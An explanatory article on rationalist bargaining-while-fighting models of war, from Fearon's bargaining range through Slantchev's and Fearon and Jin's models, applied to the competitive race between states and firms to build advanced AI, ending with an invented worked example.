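# Bargaining-while-fighting models applied to competitive AI development

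## Why rivals fight when a deal would leave both better off

In political science, the bargaining model of war treats war as a dispute over how to divide something of value, such as territory or control of a government. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations, and this has since become a standard way to study war. Lake and Wan (2025) describe war as "a failure of bargaining" in the subtitle of *Paradigm Shift*. In bargaining-while-fighting models, one family of these models, the two sides keep negotiating after fighting starts, and battles and refused offers reveal each side's strength until a settlement suits both. The same reasoning might apply to a race between states or firms to build advanced AI, since the racers also spend heavily to win something they could in principle share.

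The modern version of the theory starts from a puzzle that Fearon (1995) set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys lives and wealth, and governments know this before they begin. Whatever division of the spoils a war produces, the two sides could have agreed to it beforehand and avoided those losses. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this the inefficiency puzzle. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two governments from finding a deal they both preferred, not just that a government had good reasons to fight.

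Several familiar explanations fall short of that standard. Many scholars have blamed war on anarchy, meaning the absence of a world government that could punish an attacker. Fearon accepted that anarchy leaves states free to fight, but pointed out that this freedom doesn't give them a reason to fight a destructive war. Others have said that wars happen when both sides expect to gain more than they lose, but this doesn't explain why neither proposed a bargain that would have been even better for both. Fearon set aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while their citizens suffer the harm, though he thought the second kind very important in practice. He asked whether war could still happen without either kind.

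### The bargaining range

Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which they can split in any proportion. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of taking the whole prize, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. On average, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A with less than 0.7. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war, and at 0.6 each side is 0.1 better off.

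This set of divisions, which both sides prefer to continuing the contest, is called the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and c(A) and c(B) are the two sides' costs, the range runs from p − c(A) to p + c(B), so its width is the sum of the costs. A change in relative strength moves the range but doesn't narrow it. If A's chance of winning rose to 80%, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, and B would have to accept a worse deal.

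Fearon measures the costs in the formula relative to the value of the prize, so two states that see little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense even if a war would do little damage. Rivals who think everything depends on winning have low relative costs and a narrow bargaining range, however destructive the contest.

The result rests on three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can be risk-seeking, though risk aversion widens the range. And the prize must be divisible. Some prizes seem indivisible, such as the Spanish throne, which was at the center of the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon gave this explanation little weight because states can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions on other issues. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families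 have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Powell went further and argued that a bargaining range exists even for an indivisible prize, because a lottery would be better for both sides than a war with the same odds. In his view, the difficulty is that the loser of the draw may refuse to hand over the prize.

### Private information and the motive to misrepresent it

If a bargaining range nearly always exists, there must be some reason rational states miss it. One is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or costs and the other does not. In the earlier example, if B has a new weapon that A has never heard of, B might put its own chance of winning at 70% while A still puts A's at 60%. A then insists on at least 0.5 and B on at least 0.6, for a total of 1.1 when the prize is only 1. Such mutual optimism closes the range whenever the sum of the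 two estimates exceeds 1 by more than the combined costs.

Between fully rational rivals, this result requires private information. Fearon relied on the game theorist John Harsanyi's argument that two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. Something that neither side knows therefore gives them no grounds for disagreeing. Fearon found it entirely plausible that analysts in different capitals might read the same evidence differently because the world is complicated, but he classed this as a limit on rationality.

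A state can also agree with its rival about who would win and still misjudge how much the rival minds fighting. Suppose A knows it has a 60% chance of winning but thinks B may be one of two types of rival. One type has war costs of 0.1 and will concede up to 0.7, while the other has costs of 0.3 and will concede up to 0.9. If A can make only one take-it-or-leave-it demand, both types would accept 0.7, but only the high-cost type would accept 0.9. The low-cost type would fight, and war is worth 0.5 to A. Demanding 0.9 is therefore better on average if A thinks B is more likely than not to be the high-cost type. If A puts that probability at 60%, demanding 0.9 is worth 0.74 on average, slightly more than the safe 0.7, but carries a 40% chance of war.

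A learns nothing if B simply says which type it is, because the type that would lose less by fighting gets the better offer, so both types would claim to be that one. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A warning is credible only if it comes with a step that a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to take, such as mobilising an army, and steps like that can themselves bring on the war.

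Sometimes revealing the truth is also dangerous. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, Japan would have compromised if Russia had too, and Russia might have offered more if its government had known the real odds. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had convincingly explained how it planned to win, winning would have become harder. This is probably Fearon's best case for thinking about technology, because the secret that would have made a deal possible was also a military asset.

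### The commitment problem

The second main answer is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side is hiding anything. A deal fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can relax because both understand this.

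The same thing can happen to the two states if striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose A's chance of winning is 75% if it attacks by surprise and 45% if B does. A will now keep the peace only if it gets more than 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. B can expect 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from a surprise attack, so it will keep the peace only if A gets less than 0.55. No division satisfies both. A 60–40 split would still be better for each side than a war that both start at the same moment, but neither can rely on the other to respect it. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often large enough to cause war by themselves, since the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thought they were more likely to narrow the range of acceptable divisions and make other problems harder to solve. He also thought that preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before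 its rival grows stronger, was a more common commitment problem.

Which of the two problems causes a fight matters, because fighting can supply missing information but does not by itself make a promise believable. Powell complained that political scientists had relied too heavily on missing information to explain war. In most of their models, two states that knew everything about each other would never fight, since conceding whatever the stronger side could win would always be better than fighting. Those models fit poorly with Britain's decision to go to war in 1939. Britain had been unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it went to war as it became more certain, having concluded that it could not live with his demands. The models also fit poorly with long civil wars, because after a few years the two sides usually know each other's abilities and determination well.

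### From a single gamble to a costly process

In the examples so far, the decision to fight ends the bargaining. A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The war is a lottery in which both sides suffer losses and the winner takes everything. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) note that Fearon's model and Powell's early ones also end the bargaining when war begins, although Powell allowed many offers and counteroffers before then. This assumption keeps the mathematics simple but leaves out most of what happens in a war, including how it stops.

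Wagner (2000) argued for changing the models in *Bargaining and War*. Wagner observed that nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop while they could still go on fighting. If so, war is part of bargaining, not an alternative to it, and a theory of why wars start must explain why the two sides have to fight before they can agree. A model in which bargaining ends when fighting begins cannot explain this.

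Wagner questions what the lottery represents, an argument set out in Wikisum's *Wagner*, a set of graduate students' notes that quotes the article at length. The 60% in the example could be A's chance of winning a fight to the finish, in which case the model describes a kind of war that states seldom fight. Or it could sum up what the two sides expect from the whole conflict, including later negotiations. But then the number already includes the settlement that the theory is supposed to explain, and the model doesn't explain how the two sides reach it.

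Wagner borrowed the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz's distinction between absolute war, which aims to disarm the enemy completely, and the more limited wars that states actually fight. In Wagner's model, the two sides take turns making offers while they fight. Each period of fighting does damage and has some chance of disarming one side, and either side can end the war by accepting the other's latest offer. If both sides knew all the odds, they would settle before the war began. Because they do not, they use limited fighting as "an experiment," in Wagner's words, to test competing hypotheses about how an absolute war would end.

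These costly-process models represent war as a series of costly rounds with bargaining between them, each carrying some chance of final victory or defeat. Leventoglu and Tarar list half a dozen, most of them published between 2000 and 2004. Older models have to explain only why a war starts, and the war then simply has a result. A costly-process model must also explain how long the war lasts and why the losing side accepts terms it refused a month earlier.

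### Who is racing in AI, and for what

The AI race of late 2026 is between states, chiefly the United States and China, and between firms. The leading American firms are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each firm also competes with others in its own country. Volz and Metz (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put the leading American models around six months ahead of the Chinese ones. But Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were winning customers worldwide on price, and TIME's *6 Graphs That Show Who’s Really Winning the US–China AI Race*, which covers computing power, talent, energy and revenue, warned that the American lead could prove fragile.

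It is harder to say what the winner would get. According to Volz and Metz, both governments regard the race as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage. President Trump called his 2025 action plan for AI "Winning the Race", but Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told TIME that people interpret the goal of the race in many ways, including as the use of AI throughout the economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) likewise describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of the constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. The nature of the prize affects whether there is anything to bargain over. Rivals can share markets and revenue in any proportion, but a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough for its holder to impose terms on everyone else, looks much harder to divide, like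 the Spanish throne.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Analysts who spoke to ABC News saw the two countries as facing a shared risk while still competing (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). The agreement is far from a settlement, and both sides are still racing as they begin to talk.

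An AI race resembles a costly-process model more than the older kind in that the rivals compete and negotiate at the same time. Such a race might end as these models say wars end, with the rivals learning enough from each round to agree on terms that both prefer to carrying on. For the comparison to hold, the race must produce results that rivals can observe, continuing must harm them in some way, and a racer that wants to stop must be able to.

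## How fighting and refused offers reveal strength

Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, put battles and refused offers into one model and asked which does more to bring the two sides together. The other main models omit or simplify one of the two.

### Slantchev's war of many battles

In Slantchev's model, A and B dispute a prize and take turns making offers. A proposes a division, and the war ends if B accepts it. If B refuses, they fight one battle, and B then makes a counteroffer. This goes on until one side accepts an offer or loses the war outright. Slantchev measures A's military position by how many of N objectives, such as towns or forts, it holds. Each battle is over one objective, so A's total rises by one if it wins and falls by one if it loses. A takes the whole prize if it holds all N objectives, and B takes it if A holds none.

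Suppose there are four objectives, A starts with two, and A wins 60% of battles. Its chance of winning a war fought to the finish is then about 69%. Winning the first battle would raise that chance to 88%, and losing would cut it to 42%. A small advantage in each battle raises the chance of winning the war by more when there are more objectives. With six objectives, three of them A's at the start, A's chance is 77%.

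Fighting is costly because both sides receive less in each period of war than they did before it. For A, the value of fighting to the finish from position k is

W(k) = (1 − δ)b + δ[pW(k + 1) + (1 − p)W(k − 1)]

where p is A's chance of winning a battle, b is what A receives during a period of fighting, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much A cares about the future. B's formula is similar. The two values always add up to less than the whole prize, so there is a bargaining range at every military position. If both know p, they settle at once, even though neither can predict the next battle.

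Slantchev then supposed that B knows p and A does not. A thinks B may be one of three types: weak, middling or strong. For example, A might win 60% of battles against a weak B, 50% against a middling one and 40% against a strong one, and start by thinking the three types equally likely. If A loses a battle, it can revise the probability of each type by Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the chance of losing to that type (0.4, 0.5 or 0.6) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The probability that B is strong rises from 33% to 40%, and the probability that B is weak falls to 27%. If A wins the next battle, the probabilities return almost exactly to their starting values.

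When both sides are patient enough, the three types of B settle at different times. A's first offer is one that only a weak B accepts. It is just good enough that a weak B gains nothing by refusing, fighting a battle it will probably lose, and then making a middling B's demand. If B refuses, A knows that B isn't weak. After the first battle, a middling B makes a counteroffer that A accepts. A strong B instead demands something it knows A will refuse, such as the whole prize, and they fight a second battle. By then A knows that B is strong and makes an offer that a strong B will accept. The war therefore lasts at most two battles, though it would last longer with more types because A would need more fighting to tell them apart.

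A strong B fights the second battle only to show that it isn't middling, so the better deal it gets afterwards has to be worth the delay. The condition, for a prize worth 1, is

p(middling) − p(strong) > [(1 − δ) / (δ(1 − q))] × [(1 − b(A) − b(B)) / (V(k + 1) − V(k − 1))]

The left side is how much likelier A is to win a battle against a middling B than against a strong one, which is 0.1 in the example. On the right, q is the probability A currently gives to B being strong, and 1 − b(A) − b(B) is what the two sides waste in each period of fighting. V(k + 1) − V(k − 1) is how much better A's eventual deal with a strong B would be if A won the next battle than if it lost. A strong B therefore holds out when the types differ a lot, fighting wastes little and both sides care about the future. Otherwise it settles along with the middling type. Greater uncertainty about strength lengthens wars.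 Patience does too, although theorists of international relations usually expect concern for the future to help states cooperate.

### What A learns from a battle and from a refusal

A learns about B's strength slowly from battles. With the odds above, and in a war over enough objectives to allow it, A would have to lose seven battles in a row before it put the probability that B is weak below 5%, and no number of defeats would bring that probability to zero. But if B refuses an offer that it would accept if it were weak, A can immediately conclude that B is not weak.

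A weak B can make the same speeches and demands as a strong one, but it can't keep winning battles as a strong one would. Slantchev therefore describes fighting as a noisy source of information that is hard to manipulate, and negotiation as a more precise source that is easy to manipulate. The two sources depend on each other. A learns from a refusal only because refusing leads to another battle, which a weak B is less willing to risk.

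A refused offer and a battle result can be conflicting evidence of strength. Suppose B refuses A's first offer, and A now thinks B is equally likely to be middling or strong. If A then wins the battle, its probability that B is strong falls from 50% to 44%. A asks for more, both because B seems weaker and because A now holds another objective. If A had lost, the probability would have risen to 55%. In some cases a strong B will refuse to settle just after A wins a battle but would have settled if A had lost it. Slantchev thought this might help explain why armies so often try to gain ground just before talks.

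Slantchev concluded that A usually learns more from offers and refusals than from battles, but acknowledged that this is partly a result of how the model works. In the model, a side that refuses an offer must make a counteroffer, so it can't keep quiet about what it would accept, whereas real governments can. Because offers reveal so much, Slantchev suggested, governments may prefer not to negotiate until after an armistice. If they do wait, they must rely more on battles for information and will learn more slowly than the model implies.

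A's uncertainty about B's strength helps a weak B, which gets a better first offer than it would if A knew the truth, because A has to offer more than B could gain by pretending to be strong. The same uncertainty hurts a strong B, which has to fight for terms that A would otherwise have offered at the start. Strong states therefore have a reason to reveal their strength, and weak states have a reason to oppose this openness.

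### The principle of convergence

Slantchev drew the principle of convergence from this model. It holds that fighting stops being useful once both sides agree on how likely each outcome is, even if they don't agree on who will win. If A and B both come to think that A has a 60% chance of victory, they would learn nothing important from more fighting and can settle, even though B might well have won. Earlier writers had often argued that a war can't end until the military trend is clear. Slantchev's condition is easier to meet, and he thought it explained why so many wars end before either side is close to defeat.

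By the same reasoning, a war can start without mutual optimism. A weak B might begin a war it expects to lose if A overestimates B's strength, because B can fight briefly, accept an offer that reflects A's mistake, and end up better off.

The model assumes that p stays the same throughout the war, so every battle is evidence about the next one. If one side introduces a better weapon halfway through, earlier results say less about who will win later. Slantchev mentions this case but does not model it. He expected such an innovation to prolong the war if the side that gained from it then refused terms it would have accepted before. It could also shorten the war if a weak state found it could no longer extract concessions from a much stronger opponent.

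Even when the odds are fixed, more information does not always make peace more likely. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) considers a simpler case where A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand, and B knows A's chance of winning but A doesn't. Suppose A thinks every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A's best demand is 0.9 of the prize, which leads to war 80% of the time. Now suppose A loses a skirmish before making its demand. A becomes more pessimistic and asks for only 0.7, but B is now more likely to be strong enough to refuse even that, and the risk of war rises to 84%. If A wins the skirmish instead, the risk falls to 67%.

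A skirmish therefore reduces the risk on average in this example, but has an even chance of increasing it. Fey found that a single piece of bad news increases the risk whenever the combined costs of war are less than a quarter of the prize. With five pieces of news and combined costs below about 0.12, A has at least a one-in-six chance of ending up more likely to fight than if it had learned nothing. Letting A make an extra offer before the skirmish doesn't help, because every type of B refuses it. The risk does eventually fall to zero if the skirmishes continue for long enough, so the principle of convergence holds in the long run, but rivals who have learned a little about each other may be in more danger than if they had learned nothing.

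The result also depends on what A is unsure about. *Slow to Learn*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines uncertainty about how far one side wants to conquer the other. In a one-shot negotiation, this has the same effect as uncertainty about who would win. When the sides bargain while fighting, however, the types never fully separate, and the usual convergence does not occur.

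### Powell's rising offers

Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) simplifies the negotiations by having A, the side that lacks information, make all the offers. Each time B refuses and they fight, one of them may collapse. A begins with a low offer and raises it as the war goes on. This is called screening. Weaker rivals accept offers that stronger ones refuse, so A learns about B's strength from its reply.

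A weak B knows that a better offer is coming, so A has to give it a reason not to wait. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, worked out the sequence of offers for a version of Powell's game with only two types of B. Suppose that fighting to the finish is worth 0.3 of the prize to a weak B and 0.5 to a strong one. A's last offer will be 0.5, the least a strong B will accept. Suppose also that 75% of rounds against a weak B end with both sides still standing. If a weak B turns down A's second-to-last offer, it has a 75% chance of reaching the offer of 0.5 and a 25% chance that the war will be decided first, which is worth 0.3 on average. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, refusing is worth 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.45, so A has to offer 0.45. By the same calculation, A's last four offers are about 0.38, 0.41, 0.45 and 0.5. The offers rise because a weak B that refuses early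 has to survive more rounds before it can collect 0.5.

A also learns from the fact that the war is still going on. If a strong B is harder to defeat than a weak one, each round that ends without a collapse makes a strong B more likely. The effect is easiest to see in odds, meaning the probability that B is strong divided by the probability that it is weak. After r rounds without a collapse,

new odds = original odds × (s/w)^r

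where s is the chance that a round against a strong B ends without a collapse, and w is the same chance for a weak B. If s is 90% and w is 75%, each round multiplies the odds by 1.2. If A began by thinking that B was three times as likely to be weak as strong, the odds will be about even after six rounds. After 12 rounds, B will be about three times as likely to be strong.

This counts only the information from fighting. If a strong B would certainly refuse one of A's offers and a weak B would refuse it two times in three, a refusal alone multiplies the odds that B is strong by 1.5. A would learn less from two rounds of fighting, which fits Slantchev's view that offers can be the better source of information.

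Powell then considered the case where A can make many offers before the first battle, with both sides paying to keep their armies ready while they wait. If A is unsure only about B's costs, it can learn enough from B's replies that the chance of a battle disappears as the number of offers grows. If A is unsure about relative power, the two sides may have to fight at least one battle, however many offers A makes first. Powell's result suggests that negotiators can learn how much a rival minds a contest just by making it wait, but that learning how strong it is will generally involve some risk of fighting.

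### Limited resources and different starting beliefs

In Powell's model, fighting changes what A believes but not the odds of the next battle. Filson and Werner (2002) instead gave each state limited resources. Every battle uses some of them up, and a state that runs too low loses the war. A can learn something about B from a battle, and the battle can also make B easier or harder to beat next time. War starts in this model when A underestimates B and demands too much, and B fights to show that it doesn't have to concede so much.

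As Slantchev points out, Filson and Werner solved their model only for cases where the two sides had the resources for at most two battles. They also allowed only two types of B, so there was no middling type to mistake for a strong one. Their later work allows more types and more battles, but they had to solve it numerically, according to *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (Langlois and Langlois 2011). Filson and Werner's particular results may matter less than the idea that a contest wears its participants down, because a rival that looked strong at the start may no longer be strong by the time the other side is convinced.

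*Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) models war as a long series of battles, as Slantchev does, but its two sides start with different beliefs about who is likely to win, even if neither is hiding anything. Suppose A is as confident as if it had seen itself win eight battles out of ten, and B as if it had seen A win only four out of ten. A then puts its own chance of winning a battle at 80%, while B puts A's chance at 40%. If they fight ten battles and win five each, their estimates of A's chance move to 65% and 45%. After 40 battles in total, still evenly split, the estimates are 56% and 48%. Uncertainty shared by both sides can cause a war in this model, because neither knows the true odds and each is sure of its own guess.

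Smith and Stam also found that a long war makes a later dispute between the same states less likely to turn violent. The longer and more costly the first war was, the shorter any later one is likely to be. This makes sense if fighting gradually reduces disagreement, because a long war would leave less of it. Slantchev objected that the two sides in this model learn only from battles and not from each other's offers or refusals, so the model explains little about negotiation.

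Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, raised a more basic objection to Smith and Stam. Most of these models share Fearon's assumption that rational governments with the same information would agree. Smith and Stam thought this unrealistic, because governments see the same event and draw different conclusions. Fey and Ramsay replied that the standard assumption allows for that. In their example, there are six equally likely possibilities, and A would win a war against B only in possibilities 1 and 2. Both countries watch a new weapon in somebody else's war, and both rule out possibilities 3 and 4. Each also has information of its own, which leaves A with possibilities 2 and 6 and B with 2, 5 and 6. A therefore puts A's chance of winning at one half, and B puts it at one third.

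In another example, the two countries agree at first that A has a one-in-three chance, and then both learn the same new fact. A's estimate stays the same, but B's rises to one half. New information can therefore make rational rivals disagree, although they will eventually agree if they learn enough.

Fey and Ramsay mainly objected that different starting beliefs explain too little. If the disagreement doesn't come from education, experience or anything else a country knows, it is hard to say where it comes from. In their view, saying that countries fight because they began with different beliefs is not much better than saying they fight because they like to. This is a fair criticism of Smith and Stam's model as an explanation of why wars start, but it doesn't show that governments begin with the same beliefs.

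### Why quick offers don't end every war

The main objection to these models from within the theory is that, if refusals reveal so much, A should be able to end a war in a few days by making offers quickly. Suppose A can make a new offer every hour. After B refuses, A will soon want to make a better offer, because fighting harms A too, and it can't credibly promise not to. A weak B knows this and loses very little by waiting an hour, so A's low offers no longer separate a weak B from a strong one. A might as well start with an offer that a strong B would accept, which ends the war almost immediately. This argument comes from economics, where it is called the Coase conjecture after Ronald Coase, who made a similar argument about sellers in 1972.

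Fearon and Jin found that the objection is right when B is hiding only its costs. But when B is hiding its military capability, wars can last for years, even if A makes offers very often. The table gives some of their examples. In all of them, A starts out thinking there is a 75% chance that B is weak.

| What A doesn't know about B | Offers per year | Average length of war (years) | Longest possible war (years) |
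|---|---|---|---|
| Only its costs | 12 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Only its costs | 365 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Its costs, and whether its chance in a fight to the finish is 49% or 51% | 12 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Its costs, and whether its chance in a fight to the finish is 49% or 51% | 365 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Its costs, and whether A can defeat it at all (a weak B lasts one year on average) | 12 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| Its costs, and whether A can defeat it at all (a weak B lasts one year on average) | 52 | 1.02 | 2.73 |
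| Only whether A can defeat it at all (a weak B lasts three years on average) | 12 | 3.42 | 8.67 |
| Only whether A can defeat it at all (a weak B lasts three years on average) | 52 | 3.02 | 8.54 |

When only costs are uncertain, moving from monthly to daily offers shortens the longest possible war from three months to about three days. When capability is also very slightly uncertain, with a chance of either 49% or 51%, the longest possible war lasts nine months with monthly offers and more than six months with daily ones.

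This happens because B's capability also affects how much A would gain by fighting. If B is hiding only its costs, A's prospects in a war are the same whichever type it faces. Any deal that a strong B would accept is then better for A than war, even if B is weak, so A is willing to raise its offer quickly. If B is hiding its capability, A's prospects are better against a weak B, and A would not want to give a weak B as much as a strong B requires.

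Suppose a weak B will accept any share above 0.3, and A would rather fight a weak B than give it more than 0.4. A strong B will accept nothing below 0.5, so the bargaining ranges for the two types don't overlap. If A offers 0.45, only a weak B will accept, and A will then learn that it would have been better off fighting. Fearon and Jin compare this with buying a used car from a seller who knows its faults. A buyer who raises the bid may learn only from the seller's acceptance that the car is bad.

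A still has to pass through this gap to reach a deal with a strong B, but has no reason to hurry. A weak B, for its part, would like to hold out for 0.5. The result is a long period in which A raises its offer slowly and B almost always refuses. How long it lasts depends on the ratio

m = (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.5

which compares the width of the bargaining range with a weak B to the difference between what the two types demand. If m is 1 or more, there is no gap and quick offers end the war. If m is below 1, and A is confident enough at the start that B is weak, the time it takes to cross the gap is roughly

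T = ln(1/m) / (ρ + λ)

Here ρ is the yearly discount rate, and λ is the rate at which a fight to the finish against a weak B would end. With a discount rate of 5% and fights that last a year on average, T is about eight months. If A learns nothing from the fighting itself, the longest possible war is twice that, or about 16 months, however quickly A makes offers. If a weak B is more likely to collapse than a strong one, so that A learns from fighting, the longest possible war is at most eight months. It is then harder for a weak B to pretend to be strong, because it has to survive long enough to benefit.

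In these examples, a settlement is most likely near the beginning or near the end. A weak B may accept one of the first offers. If it doesn't, there is little chance of a deal until A's offer has almost reached what a strong B would accept. The phrase "principle of convergence" suggests a steadier approach to agreement than this, although A's beliefs do move toward the truth throughout. Fearon and Jin consider their model, which has only two types of B and lets only A make offers, too simple to fit to real wars. The lengths in the table therefore illustrate what hidden capability can do and are not estimates for any particular conflict.

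Langlois and Langlois found another reason why quick offers may fail. In the models above, a side that refuses an offer has to wait for its next turn, and even a very short wait gives it a reason to accept now. Langlois and Langlois let the two sides choose exactly when to make and accept offers, which removes that reason. Each side then holds to an extreme position and hopes that the other will give in, and they don't try to narrow their differences until much of the war has been fought. This happens even though the model leaves out hidden capability. The result suggests that the gradual concessions in Slantchev's and Powell's models are partly due to the rule that the two sides take turns.

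Fearon and Jin's calculations also assume that A will honor a deal after B's acceptance has shown that B is weak. When they drop that assumption, the two sides may fight for long periods without making serious offers.

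## The model rewritten for an AI race

The mathematics of these models doesn't require violence. Fearon and Jin point out that their model could also describe a strike, in which a union and a firm bargain over profits and each round carries some chance that the union's leaders can no longer keep the workers on strike. An AI race appears to have everything a costly-process model needs, but in different forms for states and firms.

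### What takes the place of a battle

The table pairs parts of the original model with their closest counterparts in an AI race. The "shared hazard" is the chance of a disaster that would harm all the racers. This chance rises as the most advanced system becomes more advanced, regardless of who built it.

| In a war | Between states | Between firms |
|---|---|---|
| Battle | A period of AI development, such as half a year, in which each country's developers train new systems | One cycle of training and releasing a new model |
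| Battle outcome | A change in how far one country's best systems are ahead of the other's | A change in which firm has the most capable model or the most customers |
| Military collapse | One country gains a decisive advantage | One firm wins commercial leadership and the others give up the race |
| Cost of fighting | Money, chips and electricity that the country could have used elsewhere, plus exposure to the shared hazard | Spending on computing power and staff, plus exposure to the shared hazard |
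| Offer | A proposal to limit development or share its benefits | A proposal to slow down if rivals do the same, or to share technology or revenue |
| Settlement | A treaty that sets limits and divides the benefits | A common rule on speed, or an agreed division of the rewards |
| Ceasefire | A pause that either government can end | A pause that either firm can end |

AI development doesn't divide naturally into battles, so modelers choose the length of a round for convenience. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) doesn't use rounds. Each of its two competing firms chooses a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each firm instead chooses how much of its computing power to spend on developing stronger models. Gan's race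 begins with an AI system that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Military collapse ends a war without a deal, and a decisive advantage would end a race between states the same way. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a demanding definition of this advantage, under which the winner can get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that AI could give any country such an advantage, partly because the winner would also have to protect itself from retaliation. Models of competition between firms differ on how it ends. In Gan's model, finishing the race earlier improves a firm's odds of winning a commercial prize, but finishing first doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability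 and fall with its rival's, and only a disaster ends the competition.

Some of the other rows already have rough examples. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 gives the two governments a place to make offers. It is meant to handle AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. In the same month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. Public statements like these can serve as offers between firms.

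On September 29, five American AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. They include four layers of safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the firms develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A settlement, as the table uses the term, would also have to limit the speed of the race or divide its rewards.

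In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses keeps its capability and can resume at any time, much as an army can after a ceasefire. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), treats stopping as permanent, which is more like withdrawing from the war.

The races between states and between firms also affect each other. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts who, reacting to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An agreement among American firms to slow down would be a settlement between the firms, but either government might see it as a lost battle for the United States.

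The comparison in the table assumes that outcomes are observable, that continuing the race harms the firms, and that they can stop. The first assumption fails if a firm can hide a breakthrough. The second may fail if racing is profitable, although the chance of disaster is also a harm.

### An invented example

Suppose a leader and a rival are racing for a prize worth 1. In each half-year the leader has a 10% chance of a decisive breakthrough, which would win it the whole prize. The rival's type is either slow, with a 2% chance per half-year, or fast, with a 10% chance. Only the rival knows its type. The two never succeed in the same half-year, and both see immediately when either does. Racing costs each side 0.01 of the prize per half-year. There is no discounting, so a gain in ten years is worth as much as the same gain today. All of these numbers are invented for illustration.

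Against a slow rival, there is an 88% chance that nobody succeeds in a given half-year and the race goes on. If L is what the leader can expect from racing to the end, then

L = −0.01 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.88 × L

The leader spends 0.01, has a 10% chance of winning the whole prize, and has an 88% chance of being back where it started. Its expected value is therefore L = −0.01 + 0.10 + 0.88L, which gives L = 0.09/0.12 = 0.75. The same calculation for the slow rival gives (0.02 − 0.01)/0.12 ≈ 0.083. If the rival is fast, the chance that nobody succeeds falls to 80%, and each side's expected value is 0.09/0.20 = 0.45.

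| | Slow rival | Fast rival |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a race to the end (half-years) | 8.3 | 5 |
| Leader's chance of winning | 83% | 50% |
| Average cost to each side | 0.083 | 0.05 |
| Value of racing to the leader | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Value of racing to the rival | 0.083 | 0.45 |
| Bargaining range (rival's share) | 0.083 to 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The leader has no advantage over a fast rival in the race for the breakthrough, even if its systems are better today. It has a large advantage over a slow rival, but would still give up as much as a quarter of the prize to avoid a long and expensive race.

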